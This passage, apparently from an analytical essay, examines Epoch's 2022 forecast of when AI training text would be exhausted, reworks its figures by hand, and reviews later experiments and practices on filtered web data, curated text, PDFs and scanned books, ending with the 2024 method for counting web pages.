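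Villalobos and colleagues define "recorded" in a footnote to include any words that a digital device processes, such as those in a phone call or a video meeting, so a call counts towards the stock even if nobody keeps a recording. According to the blog Educating Silicon, only state agencies such as the American NSA have kept phone calls on a large scale. The blogger estimates that companies still store 1,400 trillion words of messages and emails, about a hundredth of the speech model's median.

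### Why the range covers three orders of magnitude

The combined estimate runs from 69 trillion to 71 quadrillion words, a factor of about a thousand. Most of the individual models give much narrower ranges. The upper end of the interval is about 6 times the lower end for Common Crawl, 10 to 13 times for internet users, platforms and speech, and 127 times for the indexed web. The models' medians differ by a factor of 1,500, so most of the spread in the combined estimate comes from differences between the models.

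Villalobos and colleagues do not state how they weighted the models. Averaging the five would have produced a narrower interval, so their simulation probably drew from one model at a time. If it had drawn from all five equally often, the median would still be around 740 trillion words, but the upper end would exceed 200 quadrillion. They therefore probably gave the speech model less weight than the others, which fits their remark that the high end came from two "highly theoretical" models that they trusted least.

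Combining models in this way makes sense when they estimate the same quantity. The platform and user models come close, since both estimate all the text that people put on the internet, and their intervals overlap. The Common Crawl and speech models estimate different quantities. Nearly all of Common Crawl's text is on the indexed web, which is only part of what internet users write, and the speech model adds private conversation. Better statistics cannot narrow the combined range, because its width depends largely on which of these bodies of text should count.

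In explaining their range for the low-quality stock, Villalobos and colleagues said they thought about 100 trillion words were very likely available to a single rich company such as Google, and about a quadrillion to all the large technology companies together. Reaching 10 quadrillion would take a worldwide effort over several years to record all text messages, phone calls and video meetings, which they considered far outside what is politically acceptable. The upper end of their range is seven times that 10 quadrillion.

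The two lower levels agree well with later counts. Educating Silicon's upper limit for good public text in all languages is 100 to 200 trillion tokens, or 75 to 150 trillion words. Including private text, the total is perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens, or 1,500 trillion words.

### Private text in the low-quality stock

These three levels classify text by who could obtain it and how, regardless of how well it was written. The low-quality stock included everything from public web pages to private email, so it differed from the high-quality stock in access and legality as well as quality. The high-quality stock also had access problems, such as paywalled papers and copyrighted books, but nearly all of it was written for an audience, while much of the low-quality stock was correspondence. Educating Silicon's figures for messages and emails come to about 75,000 words per internet user per year, near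 the top of the 2022 paper's range for everything a user writes.

Some of this private text, such as a careful email between two engineers, could be better training material than most web pages, but it would still count as low-quality because it had passed none of the filters in the 2022 definition. Developers mostly avoid such text for reasons other than quality. Educating Silicon considers private data off limits to responsible companies, and notes reports that Meta used no user data for Llama 3 despite holding an enormous collection of posts. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues left private text out of their main estimate because of legal problems and because it is split among competing companies.

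The 2022 forecast used the combined stock of 741 trillion words as the limit for low-quality data. That is close to the paper's figure for all large technology companies together, rather than for the single developer training a model. A developer that had used up 9 trillion words of high-quality text would not have had 80 times as much low-quality text to turn to. The part it could readily download, Common Crawl, was about 11 times the size of the high-quality stock and included many duplicates and some of the same high-quality pages.

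## From stocks to exhaustion years in the 2022 paper

Forecasting when a stock of text will run out also requires a projection of demand. nostalgebraist had estimated how large a model the available text could train, but not when developers would reach that size. Villalobos and colleagues summarize the blogger's result as enough text for a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Their own high-quality stock of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, would be enough for a model eight times Chinchilla's size at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. To estimate when developers would need that much text, they projected dataset size in two ways, from past growth and from the supply of computing power.

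### Demand from past growth

Epoch kept a database of notable AI models that included 79 language models. A trend line through their dataset sizes since 1990 gave a doubling time of 15.8 months, with an interval from 11.2 to 20.9 months. This is growth of 69% a year, with an interval from 49% to 110%. The largest dataset in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words. At that rate, the largest would have 5.7 trillion words two years later and 16 trillion after four.

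The starting point of 2 trillion words depends on an uncertain conversion from tokens to words. The largest dataset in Epoch's database was the one used for FLAN, a Google model, at 1.87 trillion words. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced FLAN, reports 2.49 trillion tokens of pretraining text, and Epoch's figure is that count multiplied by 0.75 words per token. FLAN was a further-trained version of the model behind Google's LaMDA chatbot, and *LaMDA* (2022) reports that the chatbot's own pretraining data contained 1.56 trillion words, which were converted into 2.81 trillion tokens. At that ratio of 0.56 words per token, FLAN's dataset would contain 1.4 trillion words.

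Google also cannot have trained LaMDA on all of this text. The pretraining run took 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, each of which performs at most about 123 trillion operations a second, so the run used no more than 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. LaMDA has 137 billion parameters, so the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives at most 760 billion tokens, about a quarter of the dataset. Dataset size counts only the text a model trained on, so the largest dataset of 2022 was probably Chinchilla's, with 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 trillion words.

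### Demand from available compute

Past growth in datasets had depended on an unusually fast rise in compute, which Villalobos and colleagues did not expect to last. Their other projection therefore starts from the compute developers would have in each future year and uses the square-root rule to find the best dataset size for that amount of compute.

The compute figures come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Projecting compute trends*. Training compute had doubled about every 6 months since 2010. Before that, it had doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-run trend of improvement in computer chips. Spending on training cannot outgrow the economy forever, so the simulations gradually slow growth from the recent rate towards the earlier one. Epoch AI gave 75% weight to a scenario in which the fast trend could last about 8 more years, 20% to one with 12 years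 and 5% to one with 18. The last column below converts the median results into dataset sizes, at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.8 words per token.

| Year | Median projected compute for the largest model (FLOP) | Compute-optimal dataset (trillions of words) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 13 |
| 2030 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 320 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³² | 24,000 |

Epoch AI called these numbers projections rather than predictions, because they show only where past trends would lead if they continued.

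### How the curves became years

Villalobos and colleagues capped both projections at the stock. In their model, a dataset grows as projected until it is as large as the stock, then grows only as fast as people produce new text. For high-quality text, the doubling time jumps at that point from 16 months to about 16 years.

Because the stock, its growth and the growth of datasets are all uncertain, Villalobos and colleagues calculated the probability of exhaustion in each year for every pairing of a stock with a demand projection. They reported the medians and 90% intervals as decimal years, so 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

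| Stock | Projection from past growth | Projection from compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 2024.5 (2023.55 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

Compared with the historical trend, the compute projection gives an earlier exhaustion year for high-quality text and a much later one for low-quality text. It has dataset size growing with the square root of compute. At first compute doubles every 6 months, so datasets double every 12, faster than the historical 15.8. Dataset growth then slows as compute growth slows. If compute doubled only every 20 months, for example, datasets would take 40 months to double. The projection has high-quality text running out before this slowdown and low-quality text during it.

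### Working the crossing by hand

With constant growth rates, the crossing takes one line of algebra. Let D₀ be the largest dataset today and S₀ the stock, and let them grow by the fractions a and b each year. They are equal after t years when

D₀ × (1 + a)^t = S₀ × (1 + b)^t, and so t = ln(S₀/D₀) / ln((1 + a)/(1 + b)).

For high-quality text, S₀ is 9 trillion words, D₀ is 2 trillion, a is 0.69 and b is 0.045:

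t = ln(9/2) / ln(1.69/1.045) ≈ 1.50/0.48 ≈ 3.1 years.

Counting from October 2022, this gives November 2025. For low-quality text, with a stock of 741 trillion words growing at 7% a year,

t = ln(741/2) / ln(1.69/1.07) ≈ 5.91/0.46 ≈ 12.9 years,

which gives September 2035. The published medians are 1.4 years earlier for high-quality text and 3.3 years earlier for low-quality text.

Rounding cannot explain gaps this large. The hand calculation for high-quality text falls just outside the published 90% interval. The published median of mid-2024 would require a stock of 4.6 trillion words, the bottom of its range. Even the smallest stock combined with the fastest growth gives the end of 2023, while the published interval begins in the middle of that year.

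Villalobos and colleagues don't explain the difference in their paper, so an explanation would have to come from the simulation code they published with it. Some combinations of inputs reproduce both medians in the column for past growth, such as a largest dataset of 3.3 trillion words in October 2022 that doubles every 13 months. That doubling time is well within the published interval. The larger starting size may come from starting the growth earlier. The FLAN paper appeared in September 2021, and 1.87 trillion words growing from then at the historical rate would reach 3.3 trillion by October 2022. This is a guess, and the earlier start would not be enough by itself, because at the published doubling time it moves the high-quality crossing to late 2024 but the low-quality crossing only to 2034.

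Correcting the starting dataset size to match what developers trained on has the opposite effect. If the largest dataset is Chinchilla's 1.1 trillion words, high-quality text would last until early 2027.

The compute column is harder to reproduce. With Epoch AI's median compute figures, the high-quality crossing falls in mid-2024, about half a year after the published date, and the low-quality crossing falls in 2033 or 2034, about seven years before the published 2040.5. By mid-2040 the low-quality stock would have grown to around 2,400 trillion words. Training a compute-optimal model on that much text would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI projected for 2040, so the forecast must have assumed a much sharper slowdown in compute growth. In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues describe a compute projection with scenarios in which spending rises to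 as much as 1% of GDP. The analysis they cite explicitly did not forecast spending, so they may have used a different version of it.

The headline range is 2030 to 2050, but it would have ended in 2039 if it had been based on past growth alone, without the compute projection.

### Why 80 times more text bought so few years

The low-quality stock was about 82 times the size of the high-quality stock, but it was projected to last only 8 years longer based on past growth and 16 years longer based on compute. Doubling the stock delays exhaustion only by the time it takes the dataset to double. A factor of 82 is about 6.4 doublings, which take 8.4 years at the past growth rate of one doubling every 15.8 months.

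New writing delays exhaustion only slightly. Over the 12.9 years of the hand calculation, growth of 7% a year makes the low-quality stock 2.4 times as large but delays its exhaustion by only 1.7 years. Growth in the high-quality stock delays its exhaustion by three months.

The same logarithm makes the exhaustion year look far more certain than the stock estimate behind it. The estimated stock of low-quality text spans a factor of a thousand, yet the two ends of that range give exhaustion years of 2030 and 2045 when everything else in the formula is unchanged. If the estimate of the high-quality stock is off by a factor of two, which the uncertain share of web text could easily cause, its exhaustion date moves by about 17 months.

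Errors in the growth rate have a larger effect, especially over long periods. With a doubling time of 11.2 months, the low-quality crossing comes in 2031, and with 20.9 months it comes in 2040. Villalobos and colleagues considered both doubling times plausible. Epoch AI later estimated that language datasets were growing 3.7-fold a year, which would have moved the crossing up to 2027. The trend line from 1990 gave equal weight to decades when researchers trained on small collections. The data available in 2022 already showed signs that growth had sped up after 2014, but the sample was too small for confidence.

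For the low-quality stock, a better estimate of demand would have improved the forecast at least as much as a better count of the world's text. However, most of the work went into estimating supply, which had five models, compared with a single trend line for past demand.

### Several dates for one forecast

Villalobos and colleagues described their results differently in different parts of the paper, and differently again when they looked back on it in 2024.

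| Where the date appears | High-quality text | Low-quality or all language text |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | likely before 2026 | 2030 to 2050 |
| Key takeaways | likely between 2023 and 2027 | 2030 to 2050 |
| Analysis | almost surely before 2027 | unlikely before 2030 or after 2060 |
| Discussion | likely by 2027 | 2030 to 2040 |
| Conclusion | by 2026 | 2030 to 2040 |
| Summary of the 2024 paper | by 2024 | no date |

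Most of these phrases fit some part of the published distributions. The abstract's "before 2026" is close to the upper end of both 90% intervals for high-quality text, so exhaustion was almost certain by that date in the model. The most likely time was about a year and a half earlier, but a reader who knows only the abstract could easily mistake 2026 for the central estimate. When Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had expected developers to use up high-quality text by that year, they were quoting the median.

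The range of 2030 to 2040 for low-quality text fits only the projection from past growth, since the compute projection's median is just after 2040. The range also starts slightly late, because the interval for past growth begins in 2028, which leaves more than a 5% chance of exhaustion before 2030.

Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that Stanford's annual AI Index had used Epoch's projections in April 2024 to warn that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. Sevilla told Quach in the same week that there was enough public data for another five or six years. Stanford's warning was a fair reading of the 2022 median, but by the time it was published, Epoch had become less sure that developers needed to train only on high-quality text and was preparing a new paper.

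### What exhaustion would have meant

In this forecasting model, the stock would be exhausted once a single developer trained one language model on as many distinct words as the stock contains. For high-quality text in mid-2024, this would be a compute-optimal model trained on about 12 trillion tokens with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 75 times the compute used to train Gopher. The forecasting model does not account for whether a developer could legally or practically collect all of the text, or for any benefit from training on the same text twice.

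Models could still have improved after that point. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger model still reduces the parameter term when the dataset stops growing, but the data term stays constant. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from the scaling laws that more data had produced about half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years. They expected progress to slow without further growth in datasets.

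Villalobos and colleagues wrote that developers who had used all the high-quality text could not entirely avoid the slowdown by turning to low-quality text, because compute would limit how much of it they could use, even if quantity could make up for poor quality. In their summary, they wrote that in theory the exhaustion dates might mark a shift from compute to data as the limit on the growth of models.

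The summary of the 2022 paper said that all of the paper's conclusions relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in the use and production of data would continue and that there would be no major innovations in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text. The paper described such innovations as likely, because nobody had yet had a strong reason to use unlabeled text efficiently and there were probably easy gains left to find. The early signs it cited were models that look up text while they work and EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learned from far less experience than its predecessors.

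The paper lists several other reasons its projections of demand could be wrong. Compute might grow more slowly because of technical obstacles, supply problems or less willingness to spend. Models that learn from images and text together might do better than models trained on one kind of data, which would in effect merge the stocks. Either development would postpone exhaustion, as would a new scaling law that required less text. Villalobos and colleagues noted that researchers had revised the scaling laws before.

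The paper's example of such a revision is mistaken. According to a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues recommended five times as much data for every tenfold increase in compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues lowered this to three times. The fivefold increase in Kaplan's rule applied to the size of the model, so the revision raised the need for text. A further revision could have moved the exhaustion dates in either direction.

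Taking all these doubts into account, Villalobos and colleagues put the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the scaling of AI models by 2040 at about 20%. In the paper's model, by contrast, developers were almost certain to exhaust high-quality text by 2027. The 20% estimate therefore relied heavily on developers finding a way around the shortage.

The 20% came from a poll of some members of Epoch's team, whose answers the authors combined with a geometric mean. They did not report how many people answered or how much the answers varied. When answers differ, a geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average. For 5%, 20% and 50%, it is 17% rather than 25%. The poll also measured scaling by training compute, so models would still count as scaling without a slowdown if developers kept spending more on compute but got less improvement for it because they lacked text.

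Others at Epoch seem to have shared this view. In the comments on Epoch's announcement of its dashboard of AI trends, a reader asked about running out of text by 2040. Another commenter replied that there was a "soft consensus" at Epoch that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than compute. The team expected better data efficiency and model-generated text to make up for the shortage, although the commenter added that this was based more on intuition than on rigorous research.

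## Experiments comparing filtered web text with curated text

The 2022 forecast counted high-quality text as a separate stock because developers believed that good models needed books, papers and other curated text. Researchers at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the company LightOn soon tested this belief, as the institute prepared its Falcon models. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a model of GPT-3's size needs 3.5 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as the largest public English datasets then held. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) cited the 2022 forecast as a sign that text might soon limit progress. Every curated source needs its own processing and yields limited text, so they tried to clean ordinary web pages well enough to do without curated sources.

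### Cleaning the crawl

Penedo and colleagues started from the raw pages in every Common Crawl release from 2008 to early 2023. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. A filter on web addresses drops pages from 4.6 million blocked domains, most of them pornographic, and pages whose addresses contain telltale words.
2. An extraction program keeps the main text of each page and discards menus, headers and advertisements.
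3. A language classifier keeps the English pages.
4. The rules that Rae and colleagues wrote for MassiveWeb remove spam and repetitive pages.
5. A line filter deletes leftovers such as "3 likes" and sign-in prompts. If these make up more than 5% of a page, the whole page goes.
6. Deduplication uses both of the methods that Lee and colleagues had described. The search for near-duplicates computes 9,000 numerical fingerprints per page, compared with 10 for the Pile, and so finds more copies.

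About 12% of the crawled documents made it through the pipeline, leaving five trillion tokens of English text. Penedo and colleagues did not use a classifier trained to recognize good writing, because they feared it would introduce bias. They also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv, Reddit, GitHub and other websites used in the Pile, so these sources could not determine the result of the comparison.

RefinedWeb contains a lot of professional writing. Its largest sources include CNN, the New York Times and the scientific publishers Springer and BioMed Central, alongside blogging platforms. Villalobos and colleagues would have classed news and scientific papers as high-quality text in 2022. The experiments therefore compare two ways of collecting text more than they compare amateur writing with professional writing.

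### Small models with identical training

For the first comparison, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 27 and 60 billion tokens respectively, close to the Chinchilla ratio, changing only the dataset. They averaged accuracy over six English tasks. The models had to pick the sensible continuation of a passage, work out what a pronoun refers to, judge everyday physical situations, and answer yes-or-no and science questions. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no worked examples. For each question, the test software took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Guessing would give 37.5% on average.

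| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, after all six steps | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| RefinedWeb before deduplication | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| C4 (web) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| OSCAR, 2021 version (web) | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| OSCAR, 2022 version (web, not deduplicated) | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| The Pile (curated) | 53.4% | 57.9% |

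Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) used repeated training runs in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* to estimate a standard deviation of 0.69 points, and considered a difference of more than 1.38 points very likely to be real. They list only four tasks for the same scores, so the estimate may not apply exactly. RefinedWeb's lead over the Pile exceeds that threshold for both the smaller model (2.8 points) and the larger one (1.9 points), but its lead over C4 does not.

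C4, a free web dataset that had existed since 2019, also beat the Pile, the standard curated dataset, by 2.3 and 1.7 points. It was therefore already ahead on these tasks when Villalobos and colleagues made their forecast. But it had only about 360 billion tokens, far too few for the models that developers were planning.

Much of the Pile's disadvantage came from poor cleaning. When Penedo and colleagues ran the Pile through their own filters and deduplication, they removed two thirds of it, and the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%. That left the Pile one point behind RefinedWeb, a difference within the noise. After similar cleaning, the source of the text hardly mattered, at least for these six tasks.

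### The comparison with GPT-3

Penedo and colleagues next trained models of 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, and a 1.3-billion-parameter control on the Pile. Almazrouei and colleagues later published the scores below, which are averages over five tasks. OpenAI offered the two GPT-3 models under the names babbage and curie.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Average accuracy |
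|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon test model | RefinedWeb | 1.3 billion | 50.1% |
| Control | The Pile | 1.3 billion | 47.1% |
| GPT-3 babbage | OpenAI's mix | 1.3 billion | 47.8% |
| Falcon test model | RefinedWeb | 7.5 billion | 55.3% |
| GPT-3 curie | OpenAI's mix | 6.7 billion | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | The Pile | about 6 billion | 53.5% |

Penedo and colleagues reasonably concluded that models trained only on web text could match GPT-3. A claim to have beaten it would be harder to defend, because the larger RefinedWeb model used 30% more training compute than its GPT-3 counterpart, and because OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3 are higher than those outside testers got through its public interface.

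GPT-3 is a poor example of a model trained on curated text, since web pages made up more than four fifths of its mix. The control model trained on the Pile is better evidence because it had the same size, code and training length as the smaller RefinedWeb model, and it scored three points lower. Villalobos and colleagues relied on such experiments in 2024 when they merged their stocks of high-quality and low-quality text.

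### How the choice of test decides the winner

Gao and colleagues had found the opposite when they tested models on text from the Pile's own sources. Penedo and colleagues mostly tested common sense and general knowledge, and training on patents, court opinions or program code helps little with those.

In an early experiment with models of 1 billion parameters, the model trained on the Pile predicted the Pile's own text better than models trained on deduplicated versions of RefinedWeb. It needed 0.88 bits per byte, while they needed 1.05 to 1.08. On Wikipedia articles the scores were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.66, even though RefinedWeb contained no Wikipedia pages. Almazrouei and colleagues thought that prediction scores on the Pile mostly reflect formatting. That is plausible for Wikipedia, which has a standard layout, but the gap of about 20% on the Pile, which is full of papers, law and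 code, probably also reflects vocabulary and subject matter missing from RefinedWeb.

The full Falcon models also suggested that the small tests had missed a weakness of web text. Falcon-40B beat the 34-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, with less training compute, but scored lower on the MMLU exam questions, with 57.0% against 62.6%. The smallest Falcon model got 28.0% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while the smallest LLaMA 2 got 45.3%. Almazrouei and colleagues suspected that their training data had too many web pages and too few technical sources similar to the exams in style and content. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess because the models also differed in design and training length.

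### Replacing web pages with books, conversations and papers

Even if web text matches curated text, adding curated text to it could still help, so Almazrouei and colleagues tested this separately. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and replaced 1, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the RefinedWeb text with one kind of curated text, either books, conversations or technical text. The books came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works. The conversations included Reddit, Stack Overflow and film subtitles, and the technical text consisted of arXiv papers, biomedical articles and patents. All of the curated text went through similar filtering and deduplication.

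No proportion of books, technical text or conversations significantly improved average accuracy on seven zero-shot tasks. Proportions of books or technical text above 50% made the models clearly worse. Conversations did the least harm, even at 100%. Almazrouei and colleagues suggested that conversations might be more varied, or might resemble the tasks more closely, because people in them ask and answer questions.

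This is good evidence against the old assumption that a third or half of the training mix must be curated, but weaker evidence about what books can contribute. We can learn little about modern textbooks from a library of old novels and histories, and the tests used short passages, where a model cannot benefit from having read a long argument from beginning to end. Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledged the second problem and expected specialized text to help with specialized tasks. They also set a wide significance threshold of three standard deviations, so they could have missed a gain of about a point.

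There is also some doubt about which books they used. They put their supply from Project Gutenberg at 215 billion tokens, which would be about 1.7 million books of average length, but Project Gutenberg has fewer than 100,000.

The institute kept some curated text in the final Falcon dataset anyway. Books made up 6% of the dataset, conversations 5%, code 3% and technical text 2%. In a small trial, training on the full mix gave scores of 53.5% on one set of tasks and 42.3% on another, compared with 53.2% and 43.4% for RefinedWeb alone. Almazrouei and colleagues included the curated text hoping it would help with uses their tests did not cover.

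### DoReMi's search for a better mix

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to set the proportions of the Pile's 22 sources, without deciding in advance which sources were good. First, a small reference model trains on the default mix. Then a second model of the same size, the proxy, trains while the algorithm keeps adjusting each source's weight. The average weights over the whole run become the mix for a much larger model.

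The second step solves

min over θ, max over α of Σ αᵢ × [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref)].

Here αᵢ is the weight of source i, Lᵢ(θ) is the proxy's loss on that source and Lᵢ(ref) is the reference model's loss. The difference in brackets is the excess loss. It is large when the reference model has learned a source but the proxy has not yet done so, and the algorithm then raises that source's weight. Nearly random text gets little weight because neither model can predict it, and very easy text gets little because the proxy learns it quickly.

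The results depended on the size of the proxy. The table groups the 22 sources and gives their shares in tokens, so the default column differs from Gao and colleagues' figures.

| Source | Default mix | Mix from a 280-million-parameter proxy | Mix from a 1-billion-parameter proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl pages | 11% | 61% | 12% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 12% | 10% | 33% |
| Wikipedia | 9% | 7% | 10% |
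| Books | 9% | 4% | 10% |
| Scientific papers and abstracts | 30% | 5% | 22% |
| Code | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Everything else | 23% | 12% | 13% |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the mix from the smaller proxy averaged 26.6% on five question-answering and reading tasks, compared with 20.0% for a model trained on the default mix. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share the algorithm had cut by at least 90%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz whose questions draw on Wikipedia, rose from 24.6% to 34.9% although the mix contained less Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that very predictable and very unpredictable sources need few examples, and that what a model learns from varied web text carries over to the rest.

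The mix from the larger proxy raised the average by only 2.3 points. Xie and colleagues suspected that their algorithm works badly with larger proxies, and they thought the difference between the two mixes was a sign that there may be more than one good solution. On Google's GLaM data, the algorithm gave books 17%, close to the 20% that Google had chosen by testing models on tasks. The DoReMi results therefore support giving web text a larger share of the Pile, but they don't show that books are generally dispensable.

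These mixes also show how much the 2022 stock estimate depends on the assumed share of books, papers and code. That share is 10.7% in the smaller proxy's mix, which would imply a high-quality stock of 28 trillion words, and 33% in the larger proxy's mix, which would imply 9 trillion, matching the published estimate.

### Better filters and the remaining value of curated text

RefinedWeb filtered text with simple rules. Later datasets added classifiers that look for particular kinds of writing, which closed some of the gaps seen in Falcon. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes a collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a subset, FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text. Models trained on the subset did much better on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, so filtering can find web text that helps models answer exam questions.

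*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project in which teams compete to build the best training dataset, includes the most direct test of adding curated sources to filtered web text. Its developers took four web datasets and replaced a third of each with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv papers and GitHub code, in the proportions Meta had used for the first LLaMA. Models with about 1 billion parameters performed better with the curated text when the web data came from C4, RefinedWeb or the web portion of RedPajama, another open dataset. With the project's own DCLM-Baseline, which had the best filter, adding curated text lowered the average score from 31.1 to 29.9.

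The gain for RefinedWeb conflicts with the Falcon experiments, in which no kind of curated text improved the same dataset. Differences between the tests could explain this. Almazrouei and colleagues added one kind of text at a time, while the DataComp-LM mix combined five sources, including Wikipedia and code, and the tests used different evaluation tasks. Whichever result is more typical, the value of curated text depends on how good the web text already is. The loss for DCLM-Baseline was measured with one recipe at one scale, and a smaller share of books or papers might have done no harm.

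Which filter is better also depends on the task. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, compares models trained on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM's filtered text. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU, ARC and another set of science questions. Those trained on DCLM scored higher on two tests of common sense, probably because its filter favors explanations in a conversational style. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM kept most of both advantages. The title of another study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), states the general rule. If quality depends on the task, neither books nor web pages can be ranked higher for all purposes.

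Even the advantage of filtered over unfiltered text may not last as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a model of 1 billion parameters eventually reached a lower loss on a lightly processed pool of crawl text than on any of the filtered versions. This required a large enough model and long enough training, and the pool caught up earlier when the model was larger. The researchers measured loss rather than skill at particular tasks, and 1 billion parameters is still tiny. But the trend makes it risky to apply any of the small-model results above to the largest models, including those that favor web text.

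### PDFs and printed books

By 2025, some dataset builders had used up the web text that was easiest to collect and were looking for denser text. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) reports that two rounds of FineWeb had effectively exhausted the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl, so the company's researchers turned to PDFs. These make up only about 0.6% of the crawl, but the researchers extracted more than 3 trillion tokens from them in over 1,000 languages. They had to download many of the files again because Common Crawl used to cut off anything larger than one megabyte, which left a quarter of the PDFs in one 2023 crawl incomplete.

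They argue that PDFs such as reports, manuals and government papers are rich in information because they take effort to write, and that they supply the long documents that open datasets lack. The first claim is an assumption about quality much like the one in the 2022 paper. The second concerns the value of long documents, which the Falcon experiments could not measure because they used short passages. PDFs are also hard to assign to either grade of text, since they come from a web crawl but often contain the kind of professional writing that Villalobos and colleagues had counted as high-quality.

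AI companies have worked hard to get printed books. Anthropic disclosed in court that it had bought used books to scan, and Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026) quotes a document that describes a hydraulic machine for cutting books apart. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company trains its Claude models on public web data, commercially acquired datasets and data it generates itself, and that it buys books through regular commercial markets.

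Amazon does the same on a large scale. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (404 Media, August 2026) describes how reporters had a bookseller hide a tracking device in an order they suspected was for AI training. The order was for around 1,000 books, according to a passage from the report quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026). The device ended up in an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut the bindings off books and scan the pages.

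Other reports from that summer are weaker evidence. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* described an offer by the database company ISBNdb to find printed books for AI developers. 404 Media later reported that ISBNdb had removed the offer, called it a test of market interest and denied ever buying, scanning or selling a book for AI training. Booksellers have noticed large anonymous orders, but TechSpot found no direct confirmation that these came from particular AI companies.

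The confirmed purchases make little sense as a way to get more tokens. A million books contain about 125 billion tokens at the length the 2022 paper assumed, which is less than 1% of FineWeb. A company that buys and scans them must expect a page of a book to be worth much more than an average web page, or want something that the web lacks. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic planning documents that suggest the second reason, that the company wanted to keep its chatbot from sounding like "low quality internet speak". None of the benchmarks in the experiments above measures prose style. The purchases show only what the companies expect, and the companies have not published tests of how much the books helped.

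Developers may also get more from curated text by using it late in training. Many now train in two stages, first on a very large dataset and then on a smaller, higher-quality one. The Falcon and DataComp-LM experiments mixed curated text in throughout training, so they could not show the effect of using a small amount at the end.

The evidence now supports using curated text to supplement filtered web text. Web pages are enough to train a generally capable model, but books, papers and code probably still help with specialized subjects, long documents and style. A developer who ran out of books could therefore keep enlarging the dataset with web pages, though the model would probably be somewhat weaker in these areas. The developer would not face the general shortage of usable text forecast in 2022.

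## How the 2024 revision built one stock

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues had counted books, papers and code and inferred the amount of good web text from them. Once filtered web pages could train a model about as well as curated text, it made more sense to begin with the web. In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues start from all public web pages, discard the share that is too poor to train on, and add the value of training on the rest more than once:

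effective stock = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token × usable share × gain from repetition.

For the raw amount of text, they take 250 billion pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, at 4 bytes per token:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. It is higher than the hand calculation, probably because it comes from whole distributions instead of single values. The average of the estimates of the page count, for example, is 330 billion, which would give 580 trillion tokens. The page count also causes most of the uncertainty, since its upper limit of 1.2 trillion pages is enough by itself to produce the 2,100 trillion tokens.

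### How many pages Google lists

Nobody outside Google can count its index directly. Villalobos and colleagues used a method from *Estimating search engine index size variability*, in which van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016) infer the size of an index from how often ordinary words turn up in it. Suppose a word occurs on a fraction f of the pages in a large sample of the web, and the search engine reports h pages containing that word. The number of pages in the index is then about

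N ≈ h / f.

The website *daily estimated size of the World Wide Web*, which applies this method, gives the word "the" as an example. If Google reports 14.1 billion pages containing it, the estimate for the whole index is 23.6 billion pages, which in effect assumes that about 60% of pages contain the word.

Epoch did this with 100 words, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from very common to rare. It took the word frequencies from RefinedWeb and the hit counts from Google. The 100 estimates formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. This interval seems to describe how much the estimates varied from word to word. Random errors largely cancel across 100 words, so the median would be accurate to within about 20% if there were no other sources of error.

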